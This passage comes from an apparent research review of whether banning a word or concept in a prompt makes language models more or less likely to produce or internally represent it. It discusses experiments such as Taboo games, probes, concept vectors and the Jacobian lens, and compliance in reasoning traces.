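| 1 | about 306 | 306 |
| 10 | about 80 | 800 |
| 100 | about 58 | 5,800 |

Running more traces per prompt averages out the randomness within each prompt, but not the differences between prompts. Going from 10 traces per prompt to 100 saves only about 22 prompts and requires seven times as many traces in total. To detect a difference of five points, the researcher would need four times as many prompts.

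The formula becomes unreliable for small experiments. GYROval cites a rule of thumb of about 50 independent groups, which here means 50 prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) is stricter and warns against using the usual confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data should resample whole prompts with all their traces, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. The library can also correct for the number of comparisons, which matters when testing seven predictions on several models.

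Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, 100 runs would normally produce 100 copies of one trace, so a prompt that would have led to the tower in 60% of traces might lead to it every time or never. Measuring the probability of the next word directly avoids sampling, but the researcher has to let the model write because a reasoning trace can mention the tower at any point.

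Even 300 prompts about Paris would test only one forbidden topic. Ramnauth and Scassellati used 136 contexts covering just 17 concepts, and the number of concepts matters more for a claim about forbidden topics in general. Mann and colleagues allowed for this in their main analysis by giving each forbidden word its own baseline.

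## Does forbidding a word make a model more likely to write it?

Forbidding a word usually makes a model less likely to write it. When researchers count the words in models' output, a forbidden word tends to appear much less often than when the prompt never mentions it. In a 2024 test, one small model showed the opposite effect, bringing up forbidden topics in 36% of conversations instead of 33%. Two studies of word probabilities concluded more strongly that bans backfire. One study's author has since revised its main claim, and the other study relies on a score that can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it.

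### Counting forbidden words

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on conversations designed to lead towards a forbidden topic. For example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities is told not to bring up American ones. GPT-4 then judged whether the chatbot's last reply mentioned the topic, directly or indirectly. On a sample of 200 replies, its judgments matched one human annotator's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5%.

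Without an instruction to avoid the topic, every model mentioned it in about a third of its replies. The instruction cut this to 13% for GPT-4 and 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. It made no difference to OpenHermes-13B, and the rate for OpenHermes-7B rose from 33% to 36%. When the user asked directly about the forbidden topic, the OpenHermes models often answered the question, then apologised and explained that they weren't allowed to discuss it. They seem to have processed the rule but not applied it in time to withhold the answer.

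The instruction in these tests also gave the model another topic to discuss, such as British universities, so it was not a pure prohibition. The scoring may also have been too strict, because a reply such as "I can't help with American universities" does what the developer wants but mentions the topic.

Castricato and colleagues then trained the OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that broke such a rule and one rewritten to follow it. The test topics did not appear in the training data. With the instruction, the trained models mentioned the forbidden topic in 17% and 15% of replies. Without it, they mentioned the topic in 34%, so they had learned to follow bans in general rather than to talk less about certain subjects. If a ban backfires on one model and works on a retrained copy, the problem is probably how well the model follows instructions, not anything inherent to naming a forbidden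 topic.

The party game Taboo is a harder test because it forbids the words a player would most like to use. The player describes a word for others to guess, without saying any of five related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on 194 Italian cards. They told the models not to use the five words or any word that shares a root with one of them.

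The table shows how often models used the forbidden topic or, in Taboo, one of the exact forbidden words.

| Model and task | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B, conversations | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4, conversations | 33% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, Taboo | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning, Taboo | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Taboo | 52.1% | 2.6% |

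Neither study includes a neutral-mention control. The Taboo prompts without the ban don't contain the forbidden words, so the second column shows the combined effect of naming the words and forbidding them, which is a large drop in their use. If naming the words alone makes them more likely, then forbidding them must have reduced their use by more than the table shows. Without that control, the size of forbidding's effect is uncertain, but it is hard to see how adding one could turn these Taboo results into evidence that forbidding backfires.

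Ramnauth and Scassellati used probes to look for forbidden concepts in a model's activations, and they didn't consistently find backfiring either. A forbidden concept was generally harder to detect than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it.

### Reasoning before the description

GPT-OSS-20B gave a valid description for 72.2% of the cards when it answered directly and 97.4% when it reasoned first, a difference of 49 cards. If the model repeated the forbidden words in its trace, it could still keep them out of the description.

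Some of this gain may come from a repetition penalty, which Candussio and colleagues applied when the model reasoned to stop long traces from looping. The penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. In the software that researchers commonly use to run open models, this includes tokens in the prompt, which lists the forbidden words. The penalty could therefore have discouraged those words directly. Even when the model hadn't been told the forbidden words, 34.0% of its descriptions happened to be valid with reasoning on, compared with 24.7% with reasoning off, so about nine of the 25 points were present without the ban. An experiment that used the same penalty with reasoning on and off would show how much of the rest is due to reasoning.

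People also seem to benefit from time to think. In the same study, eight volunteers wrote their own descriptions. When they wrote spontaneously, as in a real game, 82.1% of their descriptions avoided the forbidden words and any word with the same root, compared with 97.5% when they took time over the wording. Only one of the 39 spontaneous descriptions contained a forbidden word itself, and the other lapses involved related words. The samples are small, and the volunteers described different cards in the two conditions, but the gap is similar to the one for GPT-OSS-20B.

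A description can follow the rules and still be poor. Volunteers guessed the right word from 23% of the descriptions that models wrote under the instruction, but from 85% to 95% of those that other people wrote. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes models too cautious and their descriptions vague. An experiment in which Gemma did the guessing supports this only partly. The right answer was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses for 24.7% of its own unrestricted descriptions and 11.3% of those it wrote under the ban. For GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, the ban made almost no difference. Taboo also forbids the best clues, so even a player who finds the rules easy to follow will give somewhat worse descriptions.

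### Blocking words and steering activations

Candussio and colleagues compared the instruction with software that makes the forbidden words impossible to write. The simpler version works out in advance which tokens might begin a forbidden word and sets their probability to zero. This can block far too many tokens. One card forbids "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the common Italian words for "for" and "the", so the software blocked 2,171 tokens. The other version checks each word once it is complete, and goes back to try again if the word is forbidden.

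With blocking, nearly all of Gemma's descriptions were valid (98.5% with the simpler version). For GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning, only 82.5% were valid, because 17.5% included the target word, which the other player was supposed to guess. Under the instruction, only 3.1% had included it. The prompt never told the models to avoid the target word, and it was apparently one of the likelier words left once the software blocked the obvious clues.

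Volunteers guessed the right word from 38% of the descriptions written with blocking, more than from those written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking an obvious word may push a model towards a more precise paraphrase.

They also tried to remove the forbidden ideas from Gemma's activations. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found the pattern that responded most strongly to each forbidden word and averaged the directions of these patterns. At every step they then changed the activations at one late layer:

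h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × d

Here h is the list of activations, ‖h‖ is its overall size, d is the averaged direction, and α sets how strongly to push the activations away from d. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, so this method avoids the risk of priming the model with them.

It was harder than telling the model what to avoid and, at least for this model, worked much less well. Only 55.7% of the descriptions were valid, compared with 91.2% under the instruction and 34.0% with no intervention. Nearly half of the descriptions that volunteers saw slipped into another language, such as English or French. The model described semolina as "a small, hard, round bump" of the kind people get on their skin.

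### How likely the word was to begin with

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how much the difficulty of following a ban depends on P₀, the probability that the model writes the forbidden word when nothing forbids it. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts to complete, including idioms, facts and other short texts. One was "The largest planet in our solar system is", where P₀ for "Jupiter" should be high. Rana added an instruction not to use the forbidden word and collected 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all.

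The model broke the ban in 5% of samples where P₀ was low and 44% where it was high. A logistic curve summarises the relationship:

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

In this formula, p is the probability of a violation and σ is the same function that converts a probe's total into a score between 0 and 1. If P₀ is 0.1, the total in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. If P₀ is 0.9, meaning the model would otherwise give the word nine times in ten, the total is −0.47 and the rate is about 39%. The ban is unreliable for such a word, but it still cuts the rate by more than half.

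For very unlikely words, however, the curve gives a violation rate higher than P₀ itself. This happens below a P₀ of about 0.06, and at zero the curve still gives 5%. A logistic curve can never reach zero, so this could be an artefact of the formula. But Rana also found that, among the failures at low P₀, the instruction had raised the word's probability. Bans may therefore really backfire for very unlikely words, where they are least needed.

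Many of the prompts also make the model choose between obeying and answering correctly. If the word "Jupiter" is forbidden, the model can only complete the sentence about the largest planet with something false or evasive. Some violations may therefore reflect a preference for the correct answer rather than difficulty keeping a word out. In Taboo, a model can always obey without being false or evasive, which may be one reason models did so much better at it.

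Rana's curve fits the prediction that closely associated topics are the hardest to avoid, but it doesn't favour ironic process theory over priming, or over the simpler assumption that a ban removes some fraction of a word's probability. The control is again the same prompt without the instruction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it.

### When the ban fails

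Rana compared failures with successes on prompts that had a similar P₀ and found that the instruction had lowered the word's probability by 0.63 less in the failures. For instance, if the probability started at 0.9, the instruction might have cut it to 0.2 on a prompt where the model obeyed, but only to 0.83 on one where it didn't.

Some difference of this kind is guaranteed unless the instruction lowers every probability equally, because a model is more likely to write a word whose probability has stayed high. If the instruction had reduced every probability from 0.9 to 0.4, success would depend only on luck in sampling and the two groups would show no difference. A gap as large as 0.63 means that the instruction works well on some prompts and hardly at all on others that looked equally difficult.

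The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Suppose that a fifth of all outputs are failures. The word's probability then rises in about 16% of cases overall:

0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.13 = 0.158

In the other 84% or so, the ban lowers the word's probability or leaves it unchanged. When the probability rises, the chance of a violation is about 34% (0.054 / 0.158), compared with the usual 20%. This kind of backfiring therefore matters when it happens, but it can't explain most violations, since 73% of them occur without it.

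The first version of Rana's paper, from January 2026, reached a very different conclusion. It classified 87.5% of failures as priming, meaning that naming the forbidden word in the instruction had made the model more likely to write it. The evidence came mostly from attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. In one example, the prompt was the idiom "By the ___" and the forbidden word was "book". The model put a weight of 0.30 on "book" in the instruction and 0.11 on "do not", and it answered "book".

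However, the first version looked for this pattern only in failures. The revised paper, from November 2026, also checked successes and found the pattern in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. If 20% of outputs are failures, seeing the pattern lowers the estimated chance of failure only to 19.5%. The model evidently attends more to the forbidden word than to the "do not" almost every time, even when it obeys, because it has to process the word in order to avoid it.

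The revised results remove most of the argument for the first version's advice not to name the word you want to avoid, which assumed that priming caused most of the failures. The advice may still be good, but Rana had not tested other wordings. Rana now concludes that naming a word can prime it, but that in most failures the suppression never takes effect in the model's final layers.

### What happens in the last layers

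Rana used the logit lens to locate the failures. This method treats the activations at an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and reads off the word they would make most likely. A related method splits the forbidden word's final score into contributions from different parts of the model. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's activations separately. Failures and successes diverge in layers 22 to 27, the last six of the model's 28 layers. In failures, the feed-forward networks there raise the forbidden word's score more, and attention lowers it less.

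The earlier version reported the reverse for attention, which at the last layer pushed against the word more strongly in failures (−0.132) than in successes (−0.048).

Rana also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Copying late-layer activations from a run without the ban into a run with it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.07. The activations they replaced were therefore probably suppressing the word, although Rana concluded in the first version of the paper that the late layers override the ban. In the revised version, Rana writes that these layers carry the instruction's effect in both directions, which fits the result better.

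The first version also reports an impossible result. The instruction supposedly lowered the probability of "Real", Brazil's currency, by 0.92 to 0.82, which means it started at 1.74. The method may have counted some outputs twice, because it added the probabilities of variants such as "Paris" and "Paris." with a full stop, and every output that begins with the second also begins with the first.

These results all come from one small model giving very short answers, so they may not hold for a larger model avoiding a word over several paragraphs.

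### Does distraction bring the word back?

Ironic process theory predicts that suppression fails mainly under cognitive load. Mann and colleagues looked for a similar effect in nine open models, using 5,000 prompts. Each prompt gave a topic, forbade a word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt asked for something about farm animals, forbade the word "sheep", and went on to mention that people raise cows and pigs for food. They call this kind of distractor semantic, because it is related in meaning, and compared it with syntactic and repetitive ones.

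In the first version of the study, from November 2025, they reported that the forbidden word "rebounds" straight after the ban and that the effect grows with longer or semantic distractors. They use "rebound" more loosely than psychologists do, since the ban stays in the prompt throughout. Their score compares each prompt with the same prompt at its longest distraction:

rebound after L tokens = surprisal after the longest distractor − surprisal after L tokens

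Suppose "sheep" has a surprisal of 8 bits just after the ban and 13 bits after 1,024 tokens of filler. The rebound just after the ban is then 5 bits, which means the word is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely there as after the filler.

A high score shows that the word is more likely soon after the prompt names it than much later. "You may mention sheep" would probably produce a high score too, because language models often reuse words they have just read. The score doesn't compare the ban with any other instruction, so it can't show that the ban made the word more likely.

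The score also doesn't support the claim that rebound grows with the length of the distractor. It has to be zero at the maximum length, because that is the baseline, but in the first version's results it usually fell much earlier. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, it had dropped to half its peak by the time the distractor reached between 4% and 23% of the maximum length. The models became less likely to predict the forbidden word as the distraction went on, which is not what the theory says should happen under load. The abstract of the later conference version no longer includes the claim about length. It says that semantic distractors produce the strongest rebound and that repetition helps suppression.

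The difference between kinds of distractor is more interesting because it isn't built into the score. But a passage about cows and pigs would make "sheep" more likely even if nobody had forbidden the word. To treat the difference as evidence about suppression, we would need to test the same passage after a neutral mention of "sheep". The difference also wasn't universal, since the scores for semantic and repetitive distractors were almost equal for Qwen3-14B.

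GPT-OSS-20B's average score was 10.7 bits lower than that of Bloom-560M, the analysis's reference model. The next largest gap was 4.8 bits, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-OSS-20B's result broke the trend that Mann and colleagues saw across model sizes, and they suggest that its architecture, or training on more synthetic data, could be responsible. The plain-text prompts may also have lowered its score, because OpenAI trained it to use a special chat format.

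A wider problem is that at least five of the nine models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, are base models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They process "Do not mention sheep" as a sentence about sheep rather than as an instruction. Their results are evidence of how words in a prompt affect later predictions, but they can't show that suppression backfires, because these models weren't trained to comply.

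Mann and colleagues also report that models that distinguish more sharply between neutral and negative framings show more persistent rebound. The neutral framing seems to leave out the forbidden word, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. A model strongly influenced by any word in its prompt would score highly on both measures, whether or not it understood "do not", so the correlation doesn't show that understanding a ban makes it harder to obey. With only nine models, one or two could also account for the correlation.

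Mann and colleagues examined the mechanism most directly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads, units that separately draw information from earlier tokens. The researchers tested how each of the model's 1,000 or so heads affected the forbidden word. They classed 26.7% as contributing to rebound, 29.7% as contributing to suppression and the rest as neutral, but most of the effects were tiny. A few heads shifted the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability, by as much as 4, which changes the word's odds by a factor of about 55. The heads that suppressed the word tended to be in early layers, and the few that strongly amplified it were in the middle layers.

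Rana's results point to the last layers instead. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and methods, and only Mann and colleagues tested individual heads. Both found that some parts of a model raise the forbidden word's probability and others lower it. Any prompt that makes a word relevant and also rules it out would probably produce these opposing effects, so they aren't enough to show that models have counterparts to Wegner's monitoring and operating processes. To identify something like a monitoring process, researchers would have to find components that raise the word's probability because of the ban but don't change it after a neutral mention.

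### Avoiding an answer the model can see

One study comes close to a neutral-mention control. Developers who want to train a reasoning model sometimes have good answers to a set of questions but no working. They can show another model each question with its answer and have it write the working, but the model may justify the answer instead of deriving it. An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

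In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, with 5,000 examples for each method. The ordinary prompt and the prompt with the ban both contained the answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of the ban.

With the ban, the working shared fewer words with the answer, as intended. But Peng and colleagues also measured how much the answer influenced each step of the writing:

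dependence = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If seeing the answer narrows the next token from eight equally likely choices to two, H falls from 3 bits to 1, so the dependence at that step is 2 bits. Peng and colleagues average this dependence over the whole trace.

Forbidding the model to reveal the answer increased this dependence, and so did a stronger ban that included threats. Peng and colleagues attribute the increase to an ironic process like the one Wegner described, in which the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it.

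The finding is a useful warning that a trace can look free of an answer and still depend on it heavily. It is less clear that the finding shows an ironic effect. Someone who has to talk around an answer must use it to decide what to leave out, so the text will naturally depend on it. Evasive writing is also hard to predict for a reader who doesn't know what the writer is avoiding, and this raises the first term in the formula. The theory predicts that the model will come closer to blurting out the answer, and neither effect requires that. In the white bear experiments, a comparable result would be that people's choice of other topics depended on the bear. Wegner and colleagues would have expected that even from volunteers who never thought of the bear again.

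Peng and colleagues got better results by having the model first write an outline of labelled steps, such as planning, retrieval and inference. An entry might be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full working from the outline, with the answer still in view. The shared words and the dependence both fell, and the answer became harder to predict from the working. After further training to make models use the outlines reliably, the method outperformed the bans by up to 10 points.

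This agrees with the prediction that replacement instructions work better than prohibitions. The ban naming the answer can't explain the result, because the answer was in the prompt either way. But the outline adds a stage of writing, which might help for other reasons. A fairer test would have the model write an outline in both conditions and add the ban to only one.

### After the ban ends

None of these experiments tests for rebound in the psychologists' sense, because none lifts the ban partway through a conversation and measures what follows. No published experiment seems to do this. Castricato and colleagues tested the same models with and without the ban, but in separate runs, so the models in the runs without the ban had never had anything to suppress. An experiment on rebound would be easy to run, since it needs only one more request at the end of each conversation, and it would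 test the best-remembered part of the white bear research.

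## Does a forbidden topic stay active inside the model?

Telling a model not to mention or think about something usually leaves a trace of it in the model's activations. Much of that trace comes from naming the thing, since prompts that name it without forbidding it leave a trace about as strong or stronger. The trace may help the model obey. When researchers at Anthropic removed the trace of an answer that a model had to avoid, the model gave that answer more often.

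A model that leaves the Eiffel Tower out of its plan has suppressed the expression of a concept, but it has suppressed the concept itself only if its activations are similar to what they would be if nobody had mentioned the tower. Researchers use the think/no-think task to make the same distinction in people.

### Probes and concept vectors

Ramnauth and Scassellati trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and tested the probes on new texts. A text about the concept outscored a text without it 86% to 92% of the time, depending on which tokens' activations they used. The probes therefore detect information about the concept, but a single score is hard to interpret, because one version gave an average of 0.389 to prompts that never mentioned the concept, such as a request to describe an arctic environment. Comparing scores between prompts is more informative.

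A concept vector doesn't need a trained classifier. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked models to "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

v = h(aquariums) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations on some other text, h, point in the same direction as v:

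similarity = (h · v) / (‖h‖ × ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the directions match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Lindsey acknowledges that a vector like this may carry meanings besides the intended one. It can also miss the concept. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* (2026), a replication on a Google model, found that vectors made this way did poorly at telling unrelated text from text that was about a concept but didn't name it. Vectors taken from the concept's name as it appeared in four short sentences did better.

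Like a probe, a concept vector doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Researchers can find out only by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes, as Rana did with activation patching.

### Forbidding a white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati used 17 concepts, ranging from white bears to fraud and self-harm, and each of their 136 requests came in five versions. One version didn't mention the concept, one asked for it, one forbade it by name, one forbade it by description (for example, "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and one forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

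Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B. To compare it with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, the researchers used the ban that only describes the concept. The table gives the average probe scores across layers.

| Model | Concept never mentioned | Concept forbidden by description | Concept requested by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 |
| Mistral | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 |
| Gemma | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 |

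In all three models, a forbidden concept is easier to detect than one that never came up, and harder to detect than one the user asked for. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not consistently find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which a forbidden concept would be easier to detect than a requested one.

In a few individual results, the ban by name did score higher than the request. At the last token of the prompt, in Llama's third layer, the ban scored 0.667 and the request 0.366. But in the paper's examples, the ban ends with "white bear", while the request ends with "in the description". The ban may have scored higher just because the name was closer to the last token.

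How the trace changes across layers also depends on which tokens the researchers measured. At the last token, scores for both kinds of ban peaked within about the first four layers and then faded, while the score for the request stayed high. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept while it processes the instruction and weakens that representation later. When they averaged over all the tokens, though, the ban's score stayed high through almost the whole model. With the descriptive ban, scores in all three models dipped in the middle layers and rose again in the late ones, which doesn't look like steady fading.

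These averages appear to include the prompt, which is a serious problem because the prompt contains the forbidden words. The clearest sign is in a version of the analysis that used only the tokens associated with the concept. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, the ban and the request both scored 0.802, and prompts without the concept scored 0.219. Each token's numbers at that layer depend only on the token, so "do not" can't yet have affected the numbers for "bear". The gap between the ban and the prompts without the concept was 0.583 at layer 0 and 0.588 at layer 32. Each layer has its own probe, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the probes could have produced nearly all of the layer 32 gap by recognising the words of the ban.

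The descriptive ban was meant to deal with this objection by leaving out the concept's name. A probe that recognised only the name would give it a low score, so the score of 0.553 in Llama shows that the probes respond to meaning as well. But a large white mammal in the Arctic is close to a definition of a polar bear, and any model that understands the phrase should represent something like one. Testing whether the ban adds anything would also require a prompt that uses the same description without forbidding it, such as "You may mention a large white mammal living in arctic regions."

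### Traces in the output

The concept's name appeared in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt requested it, in 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero may understate the true rate, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression. Their results for the ban by name cover 375 outputs, compared with 408 in the other conditions without such exclusions. If the 33 missing outputs all named the concept, the rate would be about 8%, slightly below the 10.0% when the prompt didn't mention it.

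They also measured how similar each output was in meaning to the forbidden concept. The ban raised this similarity by 0.012 compared with never mentioning the concept (d = 0.23). If the differences follow a bell curve, the output under the ban would be closer to the concept in about 59% of matched pairs, against 50% by chance. Asking for the concept raised the similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

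Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret the small shift as a sign that the forbidden concept still influences what the model writes. Their control makes this doubtful. Outputs written under an unrelated ban, on flowers, had an average similarity to white bears of 0.299, compared with 0.284 under the ban on white bears. Adding any ban may change the output in a general way unrelated to the concept.

A forbidden topic can also affect the text for a more ordinary reason. When the prompt banned any mention of self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. A person given the same request might well do the same, because the ban reveals what the user is worried about.

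The evidence from attention is no stronger. On average, the model attended slightly less to the concept's name under a ban than under a request. Some heads in the middle layers reliably attended to it more under the ban, but that doesn't show what they did with the information. Rana found that attention to the forbidden word followed a similar pattern whether or not the model went on to write it.

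### Not thinking about aquariums

Lindsey measured activations only on the sentence that the model copied while told to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums", which excludes activations on the prompt. Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 words and 50 sentences.

Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even then, most models still represented it above baseline. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the model's layers and narrowed towards the last ones.

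Promising a reward had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Models represented aquariums more strongly after "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" than after a version that threatened punishment. Lindsey also tested whether a negative word near "aquariums" could produce this gap by itself, using pairs of statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". With these statements, the gap was much smaller or disappeared. The gap also shrank when the reward depended on whether the user, rather than the model, thought about aquariums, so the models' activations seem to reflect who is supposed to do the thinking.

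In recent models such as Opus 4.1, the trace faded to baseline by the final layer, which directly determines the next token, but in the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Lindsey compares the older pattern to an impulse to say the word and calls the newer one "silent". Lindsey also suggests that newer models may predict the next word in the sentence with more confidence, and that this overwhelms all other signals. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* (2026) tested that idea in open models and found no clear relationship between when a model's next-word prediction settled and when the trace faded.

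The difference between "think" and "don't think" has held up well. It appeared in all 14 open models in that study, the smallest with 270 million parameters, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports it in a model that processes images. Its presence in such small models makes a simple explanation more likely. Lindsey suggests that attention carries a little of many earlier words forward to every later token, and that an instruction can mark a word as more or less worth attending to. If so, we should expect any prompt that contains the word "aquariums" to leave some trace of it.

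The trace after "don't think" is less consistent. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested 25 open models and found that most could reduce the concept's activation to about its level with no instruction, although a weak trace remained in some. In the Gemma replication, the concept was only barely more active after "don't think" than after a prompt that never mentioned the word. The replication also used a system that translates activations into English descriptions, and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. The average scores were 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention.

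Gemma sometimes treated "don't think about" as "don't write". It miscopied only four of 2,500 sentences under this instruction, and all four originals contained the forbidden word. Told not to think about bread while copying "Fresh bread was baking in the oven", it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." The new sentence leaves out the word but is still about bread.

### Naming without forbidding

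In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) included the missing neutral-mention control in a similar copying task with Claude models.

The researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how small changes to the activations would affect the words the model writes then or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Applied to new activations, the lens gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, even if it never writes them. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting and concentrated on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at several layers.

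The concept almost never reached the top of the list when the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning it put it there in most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little. When the model was told not to think about the concept, it reached the top about as often as when it was only mentioned. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the white bear effect, but ironic process theory predicts a higher rate when the concept is forbidden than when it is only mentioned.

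Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task worked better, bringing the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model tested. This suggests that the wording of an instruction matters even when it has to name the topic, which would be useful to people who write prompts. However, in the study of 14 open models, which used the same wordings and measured the results with concept vectors, "irrelevant" gave no more control than "don't think".

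The difference might come from the models or from the measures. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the concept topped the list at any layer on any token of the sentence, so a brief appearance counted as much as a constant one. A ban could have made the trace weaker or shorter without changing their result. Lindsey's averages would show such a change, but the main comparison is between "think" and "don't think". It doesn't include a neutral mention of the concept, so it can't show how much of the remaining trace came from naming the concept in the prompt.

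Gurnee and colleagues also noticed something that looks like Wegner's monitoring process. When they told a model not to think about a concept, "damn" appeared near the top of the list in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the concept. In the version trained only to predict text, the instruction not to think about the concept produced them in 30% and 17% of trials.

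Gurnee and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the failure itself causes the reaction, so the reaction isn't clear evidence that the model noticed its failure. The concept appeared in nearly every trial, which left hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The instruction alone could have brought up these words, particularly if the model's training data included stories about people failing to suppress a thought.

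### What the trace does

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what happens when the trace is gone. They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a country that the sentence was not describing. They used 63 items on which the model nearly always did both tasks correctly.

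Removing the direction for "France" from a band of middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was told to name a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the increase. Removing the "France" direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

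In this task, the trace was active, and the model used it to avoid giving the answer. That fits the helpful side of Wegner's monitoring process, but the experiment doesn't test whether the same check backfires under load. The task also required a one-word response, and the model first had to work out what to avoid. By contrast, a ban on mentioning the Eiffel Tower names what to avoid and has to hold over several paragraphs.

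Candussio and colleagues steered a model's activations while it wrote whole descriptions, but the prompt contained no ban, so their results offer little evidence about the trace a ban leaves. A more decisive experiment would give a model the Paris request with a ban on the tower and remove the tower's direction from its activations as it writes the plan. The researchers would have to leave the prompt's activations unchanged, since altering them might erase the instruction. If the trace makes the model more likely to write about the tower, removing it should reduce mentions of the tower and of things associated with it. If the model needs the trace to obey the ban, mentions should rise, as they did with France. If mentions do neither, the trace that a probe detects may be only a leftover from reading the prompt.

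Researchers should repeat the test after a neutral mention of the topic, to see whether any effect comes from the ban itself. They should also remove an unrelated direction of the same size, to check whether the removal causes general damage to the model.

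## Do models follow instructions about the content and style of their reasoning?

Open reasoning models often follow an instruction in their answers but not in their traces. In *ReasonIF*, six models followed an average of 57.3% of instructions about their answers, but only 15.6% of the same instructions about their traces. Some of the worst results came from instructions that told the models what to do, so bans aren't especially hard for them to follow. Researchers can force a trace into a chosen language or format, but the model then tends to get more answers wrong, at least on hard problems.

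### Six instructions about the trace

Kwon and colleagues wrote 300 prompts, each combining a question with one instruction. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The six instructions were to reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON (a structured data format), write entirely in capitals, and avoid commas. For comparison, the researchers also had the models write out their reasoning in the answer and apply the same instruction there, so the two conditions differ only in where the reasoning appears.

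Every model did worse in its traces than in its answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest on answers, at 78.7%, but complied in 25.0% of its traces.

Models complied most often when told which language to reason in. All six did so more than 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did. However, 14 of the 52 language prompts asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would score about 27%. No model wrote a compliant reasoning trace in capitals or in JSON, although GPT-OSS-120B managed JSON in 75% of its answers. Both of these instructions are positively worded, so telling a model what to do doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

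Kwon and colleagues set the word limits strictly enough that GPT-OSS-120B, the least wordy of the six models, would stay within them about 20% of the time without any instruction. A score of 20% would therefore mean that the instruction had no effect on that model.

Of the six instructions, "Refrain from the use of any commas" is the closest to the white bear request, because it names what it forbids. Here too, the models did worse in their traces than in their answers. Some of that gap could come from length alone, because a single comma is enough to fail and longer texts have more places for one. A model that avoids 95% of the commas it would otherwise write would comply in about 60% of texts with ten places for a comma (0.95¹⁰) and 8% of texts with fifty (0.95⁵⁰).

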